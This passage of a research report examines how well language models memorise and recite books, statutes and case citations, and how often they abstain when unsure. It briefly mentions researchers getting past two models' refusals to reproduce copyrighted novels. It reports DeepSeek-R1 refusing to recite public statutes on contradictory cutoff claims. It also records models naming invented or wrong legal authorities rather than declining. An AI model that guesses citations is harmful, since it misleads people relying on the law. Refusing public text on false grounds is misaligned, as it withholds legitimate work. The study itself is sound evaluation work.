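The 40% reduction also applies only to biographies that the model wrote freely. When the researchers asked for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed at about its level before the repetition began, while ordinary training without repetition kept improving it. Asking for the citation of a named case is likewise a request for a particular record. Repetition may only have made the model write more often about the people whose details it had learned best, a side effect that Miao and Kearns warn about, and that would do little for someone who needs one specific record.

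### Weaker assumptions

Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the argument holds under different assumptions. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) drop the assumption that the model is calibrated and consider its *innovation rate*, the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. They still assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most $K$ true statements and $|U|$ unseen ones, the expected share of falsehoods among the model's new statements is at least $1 - K/|U|$.

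Perhaps one in a million possible matches between a case and a page is correct, so almost every new citation a model produces would be false. Losing calibration therefore doesn't by itself prevent false citations. The model also has to stop producing new statements, either by repeating what it has seen or by abstaining.

The result is less useful for predicting an error rate from the training text. When Das and Srivastava express their bound in terms of the share of facts missing from that text, they have to divide the share by $K + 1$. With a million true statements and 20% missing, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 0.00002%, compared with nearly 20% under the stronger assumptions of Kalai and Vempala.

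The main experiment also differs considerably from the case of legal records. It used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. In these models, the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the human and AI judges decided only whether each new text could pass as a review, not whether its claims were true.

In some fields, some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that explores the frontier makes an average of one discovery per falsehood. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results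 published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries.

Singletons thus indicate how much a model will go beyond its training text, and whether this is harmful depends on the subject. Chemistry has regularities that make some unseen formulas better guesses than others. But if a case had 30,000 equally likely citations, a model would guess correctly about once for every 30,000 false guesses, and the correct citation would look no different from the rest.

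## Extraction experiments on how much text models recite

Some models can recite a whole novel almost word for word from their weights. Researchers showed this with *extraction* experiments, in which they give a model the beginning of a text and compare its continuation with the original. These experiments provide the best evidence that weights can hold long texts, but they also show that the amount a model holds varies widely from one text to another.

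### Duplication, prompt length and model size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could take a passage from it, give a model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), and check whether the model reproduced those tokens exactly.

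Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed exactly by 19 percentage points. Models were much more likely to reproduce a passage verbatim if the training text contained many copies of it rather than only a few. Longer prompts also increased exact completions, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages after seeing 50 tokens of the original and 65% after seeing 450.

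These percentages come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with duplicated passages, some with hundreds of copies, so they are a poor guide to the training text as a whole. The researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile. They also ran the test on GPT-2, a similar model family trained on other text. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its success came from memory rather than guessing.

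*Shared Path* (2025) found largely similar results in multilingual models. Longer prompts again produced more verbatim text, with a few exceptions. Larger models also recited more among those with the same general design as GPT-3, but not among those with another design.

The effect of prompt length is a problem for anyone who wants to look something up, because a model may have a passage in its weights but reproduce it only for a user who already has a good part of the text.

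### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation separately for each book. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors suing Meta.

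The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They used the first 50 tokens of each window as the prompt and multiplied the model's probabilities for the other 50 to get the chance that it would produce them all exactly.

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if this chance was at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gives every token a probability of 90% has only about a 0.5% chance of producing a 50-token passage. As a check, they ran the test on four books published after Llama's training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these novels, the most predictable of the other passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

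*Coverage* is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted passage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% for *The Alchemist*, and under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, and the model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

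The table shows how coverage falls when the threshold is stricter.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce exactly at least half the time cover less than half of *Harry Potter*. This figure is for ordinary sampling from a short prompt, which understates how much text the weights hold. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts grew from 50 tokens to 800.

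The researchers also tried beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable one overall. With a few words from the first line of *Harry Potter* as the only text from the book, Llama 3.1 70B generated the entire novel. The researchers' only intervention was to insert the next chapter number at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, but the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. In a statute, a skipped line could contain an exception or the section's effective date.

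Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case. Model size does not explain it, because two other models of about 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek V1 and Qwen 2.5, reached only 4% and 6% on *The Alchemist*. Which texts developers train on and how often they repeat them seem to matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish either.

### Near-verbatim recall in commercial models

A commercial chatbot doesn't normally show its probabilities, so researchers have to judge it by its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more.

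They scored the result by *near-verbatim recall*. A program finds the runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

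where $m$ is the number of matching words in the blocks that are left and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps do not count towards $m$. A block of 100 words or more is very unlikely to match by chance, so the score is good evidence of memorisation.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Gemini reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, including one block of 9,070 words, and Grok reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the request. After the researchers overcame the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the same novel and more than 94% of three other books. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0%, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. It produced more text when the researchers supplied the first sentence of each chapter, so the low score does not prove that the rest was missing from its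 weights.

Scores were much lower for most of the other books. Most runs on books still in copyright gave 10% or less. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is still about 3,700 words because the book is so long. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, closely enough for the test to proceed.

The scores mostly come from the best single run, with settings tuned to each model, so they cannot be used to rank the models. They are also minimums, since another prompt might have produced more text. Newer models may well recite more than these four, as Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of similar size.

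### Why recitation does not make a reliable record

In both studies of books, the researchers prompted the models with opening words copied from the original. A person looking for a statute often cannot do this, because they have only a section number or a description of the subject. This seems to be a serious obstacle, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorised biographies word for word but could answer almost no questions about them.

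The researchers identified the genuine parts of the output by comparing it with the original. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the models usually followed the book for at least part of the first chapter and then often diverged from it. Nothing in the output marks where this happens. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero, yet it kept the characters and the plot. Where the novel describes a creature with "flesh pale as milk", GPT-4.1 wrote "its armor pale as bone". A reader without the book would have no reason to doubt GPT-4.1's wording. Sampling many answers does not solve this. Cooper and colleagues note that a user might need 1,000 attempts to get a memorised passage and would have no way to tell which attempt was correct.

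Errors also occur inside passages that look right. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, an old man can get "a big bang" out of buying a blanket, but Grok 3 wrote "a big kick". Near-verbatim recall can prove that a model memorised a text, but it tolerates such changes because it wasn't designed to verify particular sentences. A long statute recited perfectly except for one "may" in place of "shall" would score almost 100%. A perfect recitation of section 3E.05 of the Minnesota Statutes would score zero, because the section has 58 words and the program discards every block under 100 words.

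The choice of books also affects the results. Ahmed and colleagues mostly selected titles that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorised to a high degree, and these tend to be famous books, which are more widely copied. The seven largest models in the earlier study all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that many websites repeat. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete a passage from the King James Bible that one of the test books quotes.

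Well-known constitutional provisions are probably in a similar position to the Bible. An obscure regulation is likely to be closer to *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data but of which the test detected hardly a trace. Llama could also complete the copyright notices in the new books, which it had never seen, so an accurate stock clause from a legal document is weak evidence that a model has memorised the rest of it.

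### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts have had to decide whether a model that can recite a work contains a copy of it. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that memorised song lyrics were reproductions both in the model and in its answers. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not memorising the lyrics.

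The court relied on the model's answers to simple prompts from GEMA, such as a request for the chorus of the song "Atemlos". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, comparing these answers with the lyrics was enough to convince the court. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* recounts that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to point to specific data inside the model. In the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judgment states that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

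A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had accused Stability AI of importing an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the UK in the form of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

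The two decisions rested on different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed the court lyrics that the model had recited. Sookman (2025) explains that Getty argued it did not have to prove that the weights contained any reproduction, only that making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge disagreed and held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

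US courts have largely avoided the question. Taylor Wessing notes that in Kadrey's case against Meta, the court considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and found little proof that memorisation occurred. That finding fits the measurements for *Sandman Slim* but not those for *Harry Potter*.

In July 2026, the Munich court extended its reasoning to music. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno, whose model generates songs, must pay damages. The court compared the model's storage of songs to JPEG and MP3 files, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard some of the original but keep enough for people to recognise it.

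Recognition is a sensible test for copyright, since a slightly altered song can still compete with the original. In the OpenAI case, too, the court required only that the model could reproduce the lyrics in recognisable form, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. An authoritative record has to meet a much stricter standard, so a model could contain a copy of a statute in the Munich court's sense and still get the length of a deadline wrong.

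## Closed-book tests on statutes and case citations

Closed-book tests are closer to ordinary use than extraction experiments. Researchers give a model a section number and ask for the text, or give it a legal problem and ask for the citations, rather than prompting it with a text's opening words. In a 2026 test on German statutes, the best model recited often-cited provisions well, but most models got little of the wording right. Models did much worse in a test on US case law, where they had to name the cases a court had relied on.

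### Reciting German provisions by number

Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models for the exact current wording of German legal provisions, identifying each by law book and number, such as section 154 of the code of administrative court procedure. They used two sets of 100 provisions. The exam set contains those cited most often in the reference solutions to 81 practice exams in public law, and the court set contains those that appear in the most German court decisions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the official text. A score of 100 means identical wording.

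| Model | Exam set | Court set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| Median of all 32 models | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 89.97 on the court set and 74.54 on the exam set. Only five models reached 40 on the exam set, and only three on the court set. Claude Opus 5 ran inside agent software that added its own instructions, while the other models received only the test prompt. According to the logs, it had access only to the file with the prompt, but the extra instructions may account for part of its lead.

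Size does not explain the differences. Mistral Large has 675 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion, yet Mistral Large scored more than twice as high on both sets. Since all of German federal law would fit in a tiny fraction of either model, the likelier cause is how often these provisions appeared in each model's training data. Soofi-S-Isar, whose developers gave extra weight to German text, scored about 25 on both sets, ahead of Google's Gemma 4, a general model of almost the same size. But a model adapted to German tax law scored only 14 and 17, so training on one field of law did not carry over to others.

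Of the 32 models, 21 scored lower on the court set than on the other set, even though courts cite the provisions in the court set more often. A possible reason is that courts often cite a provision without quoting it. In nearly every administrative case, the court has to state who pays the costs, and it can do that by giving the section number. The provision is then cited in thousands of decisions but quoted in far fewer.

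Models that recited the law well also tended to write better exam answers. Zubaer and colleagues had each model write full legal opinions on the 81 exam cases, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on recitation. The rank correlation for the exam set was 0.92, where 1 means the same order, and 0.75 after they adjusted for the models' general ability. This does not prove that reciting the law makes a model better at applying it, and giving models the text of the relevant provisions improved their opinions only modestly.

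### What an overlap score measures

ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the official text has $m$ words and the model's answer has $n$, then

$$R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = 100 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is the share of the official text that the answer contains, and $P$ is the share of the answer that comes from the official text.

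Suppose that an invented provision of 19 words reads: "The authority shall not disclose the record to a third party without the written consent of the person concerned." A model recites it but leaves out "not", so its answer requires the disclosure that the provision forbids. All 18 words of the answer appear in the official text in the right order, so $P$ is 1, $R$ is 18/19, and the score is 97.3.

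Another model outputs: "Unless the person concerned agrees in writing, the authority must keep the record confidential." This is a fair summary of the rule, but the longest shared sequence is only four words, "the authority the record". It scores 24.2, a quarter of the score for the answer that reverses the law.

Zubaer and colleagues told models to summarize the text in as much detail as possible if they could not reproduce it, so a ROUGE-L score of about 20 may come from a reasonable summary, a garbled recitation or an invented provision containing some common legal phrases. Unlike the near-verbatim recall score in the book experiments, ROUGE-L counts every shared word in the right order, however scattered, so a low score is not evidence that the model has stored any of the text.

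High average scores are also ambiguous. An average of 90 over 100 provisions could come from 90 perfect copies and ten blank answers, or from 100 copies that each contain a few errors. A user could work with the first model if the blanks were easy to spot, but would have to check every answer from the second. An *exact-match rate*, the share of provisions reproduced exactly, would distinguish the two models. Evaluators would still need to compare the wording to distinguish a harmless spelling variant from a missing "not".

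### Locating and reciting Chinese statutes

The German test covers 200 frequently cited provisions out of more than 100,000. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers all 306 Chinese national statutes in every available version, 424 in total. The researchers divided these into 64,849 entries by article, paragraph and subparagraph, because Chinese courts cite statutes that way. They tested ten leading models from early 2025.

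In one task, a model received the text of a provision with the name and year of the law, and had to identify where in the law it belonged. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, giving the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models followed at about 56%, but the next best, Qwen2.5-Max, scored only 24.1%. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy for article and paragraph together was about a third of accuracy for the article alone, so even when a model found the right article, it usually failed to identify the paragraph.

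In the other task, recitation, the model received the number and the date of the version and had to supply the text. Doubao again did best, with a ROUGE-L score of 55.5. DeepSeek-R1 came only fourth, though it was nearly five points better than Doubao at locating paragraphs. Elhelo and colleagues likewise found, with simple facts, that performance in one test format poorly predicts performance in another.

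OpenAI's models were among the weakest. GPT-4o scored about 3 out of 100 for word pairs shared with the official text, although it did better on similarity in meaning. Xu and colleagues conclude that it can paraphrase a provision but rarely reproduces the wording. The researchers did not separate refusals from wrong answers, which lowers the scores of cautious models. OpenAI's o1, the weakest at locating provisions, often responded that it could not answer.

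For a reader of statutes, the most useful part of the study is its collection of errors by DeepSeek-R1, the model the researchers rated best overall. The table lists four of these errors.

| Provision requested | What the official text covers | What DeepSeek-R1 produced |
|---|---|---|
| Patent Law, Article 20(1) | Confidentiality review, with "procedures, time limits" under State Council rules | The same rule, with "specific measures" in place of procedures and time limits |
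| Road Traffic Safety Law, Article 63 | Ban on pedestrians climbing over road barriers or obstructing traffic | All of Article 62, on crossing the road, followed by the correct text |
| Advertising Law, Article 45 | Duty of venues and internet services to stop illegal advertisements they know about | The correct text, followed by fines that belong to Article 64 |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 48 | Right of foreign permanent residents to live and work in China | An invented duty to report to the police for people stranded by disasters or equipment failure |

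The Patent Law answer is inexact recall, and the last one is confabulation. The other two fall in between, because the model put real law in the wrong place. These errors may be the hardest to catch. Someone who searches the statute for the last sentence of the Advertising Law answer will find similar wording and may conclude that the quotation is accurate. They would have to compare the answer with Article 45 itself to see that the fines are not part of that article.

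DeepSeek-R1 also supplied text from superseded versions of laws, and sometimes refused to answer. It declined to recite one law from December 2023 on the grounds that its knowledge ended in October 2023, and another from April 2024 on the grounds that its knowledge ended in July 2024. These cutoffs contradict each other, and the second is no reason to refuse because it falls after the law's date. Xu and colleagues classify refusals as errors because the texts are public. But several refusals directed the user to the official database, which makes them much less harmful than an invented Article 48.

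A more specialised test suggests that further training can improve results in a single field. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,165 provisions from China's Labour Law and related legislation, instructed models to output only the official text, and scored the output with ROUGE-L. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, further training in the form of eight passes through 51,236 labour-law examples. They report that the resulting model outperformed both general models and other legal models in every task category. They built the training set separately from the test, but it included other statute-recall exercises, exam questions and case materials from the same field. The model therefore probably met much of the same law again, which should improve recall according to the theory of exposure.

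Abstentions and answers in the wrong format score zero, so the test rewards guessing, as do most of the general benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined.

### Recovering the citations in a court opinion

A user looking up a statute can at least supply its number, but in common-law research the citation is often what the user needs to find. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested whether models can supply case citations from parametric memory. They turned 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade, all from the Caselaw Access Project, into 23,646 questions for 21 models.

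In the citation retrieval task, the model reads a short request written as if by a practising lawyer. In one example, a client in New Jersey was a passenger in a car that the police searched without a warrant, and the lawyer wants cases to support a claim that the search was illegal. The expected answer is the list of cases cited in the opinion that the researchers based the question on. The list in this example has more than a dozen cases, most of them New Jersey decisions. In the completion task, the lawyer already has two to four of the citations and asks for the rest.

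The researchers scored each answer with F1, which combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model found. If the model gives $g$ citations, the list has $r$, and $c$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2c}{g + r}$$

To match, a citation must have the correct volume, reporter and page, but it doesn't need the case name. If the list has 13 citations and the model gives five, one of which is on the list, the model's score is 200/18, or about 11.

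Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score on both tasks, with 6.80 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion. Scores this low would amount to less than one match per answer on a question like the one above. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its retrieval score only from 1.47 to 3.82. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specifically on legal text, scored 3.77.

Each list contains only the authorities that one court cited, and another judge might have cited different cases for the same point. A model that answered with five real and relevant cases could therefore score zero, so these scores do not mean that 93% of the citations were invented. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and had reviewers examine a sample of the citations that were not on the lists. The reviewers sorted them into nonexistent citations, wrong citations of real cases, real but irrelevant cases,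 and real cases that might be relevant. The paper gives no counts for these categories, so it does not show how often the models made cases up.

The test conditions also kept scores down. The researchers limited most answers to 400 tokens. A full citation with the names of the parties can easily take 25 tokens, which leaves room for about 16 citations, and fewer if the model explains why each case matters. The limit lowers scores on the longer lists, but it can hardly be the main reason for scores this low, since a model with room for even ten citations could have matched several.

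The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The test includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 but otherwise relies heavily on small or inexpensive models such as o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it has none of the leading models of late 2026. On the German court set, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16 and Claude Opus 5 scored 90, which suggests that the choice could matter a lot. There is no good basis for assuming that Claude Opus 5 is as poor at recovering case citations as the models in Chen and colleagues' study, or that its skill with famous provisions carries over to New Jersey search cases.

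### The misleading-answer rate

Chen and colleagues also measured what models do when they fail. They counted an answer as a failure if it scored 40 or less out of 100, and defined the *misleading-answer rate* as

$$\text{misleading-answer rate} = \frac{\text{failures that name at least one specific citation or case}}{\text{all failures}}$$

The measure covers the two citation tasks and a third task, identifying a case from its facts. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 89.24%, and the other 20 models were all above 94%. When models failed, they almost always gave a specific authority instead of declining to name one.

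The measure's name overstates what it measures. If a model gives three citations, all correct, for an opinion that cites 13 cases, its F1 score is 600/16, or 37.5, so the answer counts as misleading although it has no errors. The rate also does not measure how often the model fails, because the denominator contains only failures. It is good evidence that these models seldom abstained, but it does not give the probability that a citation from one of them is false.

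To see whether models would abstain if invited to, the researchers repeated the two citation tasks with three open models, adding an instruction that began, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." In that case, the model was to say that it could not verify the citation and discuss the legal issue without inventing a case.

| Model | Misleading-answer rate, original prompt | With the added instruction |
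|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B abstained on more than a third of the questions, while Mistral 7B almost never did. The instruction did not help any of the three models find the right cases, and their share of correct answers stayed near zero. It would still be worth including for Llama and Qwen, since a lawyer loses less time on a refusal than on a wrong citation. These models are small, however. The researchers also used a different AI model to grade this experiment, so the rates are comparable only within each row.

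### Checking a citation that is already there

Models scored much higher when the question contained a citation or case name for them to judge. In the error-detection task, they read a paragraph with one citation and had to correct any mistake in its volume, page or reporter series. Scores ranged from 41 to 76. In the case-verification task, they had to say whether a named case was the right authority for a principle, and scores ranged from 67 to 96. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifying a citation is easier than producing one.

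That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. In the error-detection task, a model gets 2 points out of 5 for wrongly reporting an error in a correct citation, or for detecting a real error without correcting it. A model that marked every citation as wrong and never supplied the right one would therefore score 40. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. A model that marked every citation as correct would get 5 points for each correct one and 1 for each incorrect one, or about 60 overall if the two were equally common. Only the legal model SaulLM-54B scored clearly higher than that, at 75.6.

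The case-verification scores are higher than either fixed strategy would earn, but the questions can reveal the answer. In the published example, the paragraph names and discusses a Utah decision about the estate of Gordon Womack, and the question is whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas case for the same principle. A careful reader can spot the mismatch and name the right case without knowing any law. This may be why Mistral 7B had the best result here, 96.1, despite scoring under 3 on citation retrieval.

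The scores for identifying a case from its facts need similar caution. A wrong case earns 2 points out of 5, so a model that always named the wrong one would score 40. Of the 21 models, 18 scored between 34 and 44. GPT-5-mini reached 74.0, which may reflect real recognition of the cases. But two very small models also scored above 50 despite recovering almost no citations, which makes the grading look too generous. The question is also slightly unfair, because the model is asked for precedents on similar issues but gets full marks only for naming the case the facts came from.

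None of these results supports having a model check its own citations from memory. One error from the benchmark is 972 S.W.2d 485, which should have been 973 S.W.2d 485. To confirm the correction, the model needs the same arbitrary volume number it needed to write the citation correctly.

### Prominent and obscure law

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind to directly compare well-known cases with obscure ones. The researchers asked models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases and checked the answers against known facts. GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages should not be applied to current ones.

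The pattern across courts and cases is more likely to last than the exact percentages. Models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from the district courts, where federal lawsuits begin. They also did better on prominent cases, as measured by how later decisions cite them. The training text probably contains far more copies of a Supreme Court opinion than of an ordinary district court ruling. The singleton rate is meant to capture this kind of difference in exposure.

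The newer tests fit this pattern but do not prove it. On statutes, the highest scores come from provisions that lawyers use constantly. On case law, the New Jersey list of expected answers includes 392 U.S. 1, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on stopping and frisking suspects, which almost certainly appears in the models' training data. Most of the other entries are state decisions with far fewer readers. But neither Zubaer and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report scores by how often each text is quoted. Frequent quotation seems necessary for good recall, but it is not enough, since the weaker models recited even the most-cited German provisions badly.

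Partial memory is also more useful for reproducing statutes than case citations. A model can fill the gaps in a partly remembered statute with stock legal phrases and produce a passable paragraph, but it gets a partly remembered citation wrong because volume and page numbers are arbitrary.

Asking a chatbot for a provision one knows by heart is a poor test of whether it can be trusted with the law. The best models of 2026 will probably pass, but the provisions people know by heart are the ones everyone quotes. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that a model can reproduce what people would actually need to look up, such as a fertiliser regulation or an appeal that nobody has reported on.

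## Tests of whether models admit what they do not know

A model that cannot recite an obscure provision is still usable if it declines to answer. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on case citations almost never declined. Results on AA-Omniscience, a large test of factual knowledge, are more encouraging. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, although the most accurate model still usually guessed. The test covers only short facts, so it can't show whether a model would detect a wrong word in the middle of a statute.

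### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test that launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. The researchers, who work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions. It drew on primary documents and well-regarded secondary sources, using the most recent version where available. The program also removed ambiguous questions and those that were too easy for leading models. Error rates on the test are therefore probably higher than on the questions people usually ask.

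Every answer is short, such as a name, a date or a number. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (answer: Faulkner County). The researchers avoided questions about page numbers and other details of a particular source, except in law, where questions can refer to specific sections of a statute.

The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. In one grading example, the model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of whom is right. This counts as not attempted, so a model can get credit for abstaining while still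 giving the user a name to copy.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures besides plain accuracy are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which removes the usual reward for guessing when a model is more likely to be wrong than right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025.

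### Converting the rate into wrong answers

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. It therefore depends on accuracy as well as caution. Suppose one model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 20 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 70. Both give 10 false answers, but the first model's rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and the second's is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

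The number of wrong answers per 100 questions follows from accuracy and either of the other measures:

$$\text{wrong per 100} = (100 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate} = \text{accuracy} - \text{net score}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from late September. Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%. The rate applies only to questions a model didn't answer correctly, so Gemini 4 Argon gave 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions (50 × 0.15). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers per 100 (37 × 0.51). Their net scores were almost identical, at 42 and 43, because GPT-6 Astra's extra correct answers made up for its extra errors.

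### Results from 2025 to 2026

When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and Jackson and colleagues also give 26%. But the model answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a revised set of 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

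The table shows the two versions separately. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final column includes partially correct answers as well as abstentions.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Neither per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, Nov. 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 62 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, Nov. 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 33 |
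| GPT-5 (high) | Original, Nov. 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original, Sept. 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original, Sept. 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised, Nov. 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised, Nov. 2026 | about 59% | 11% | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised, Nov. 2026 | 48% or less | 4% | 2 to 4 | 50 or more |

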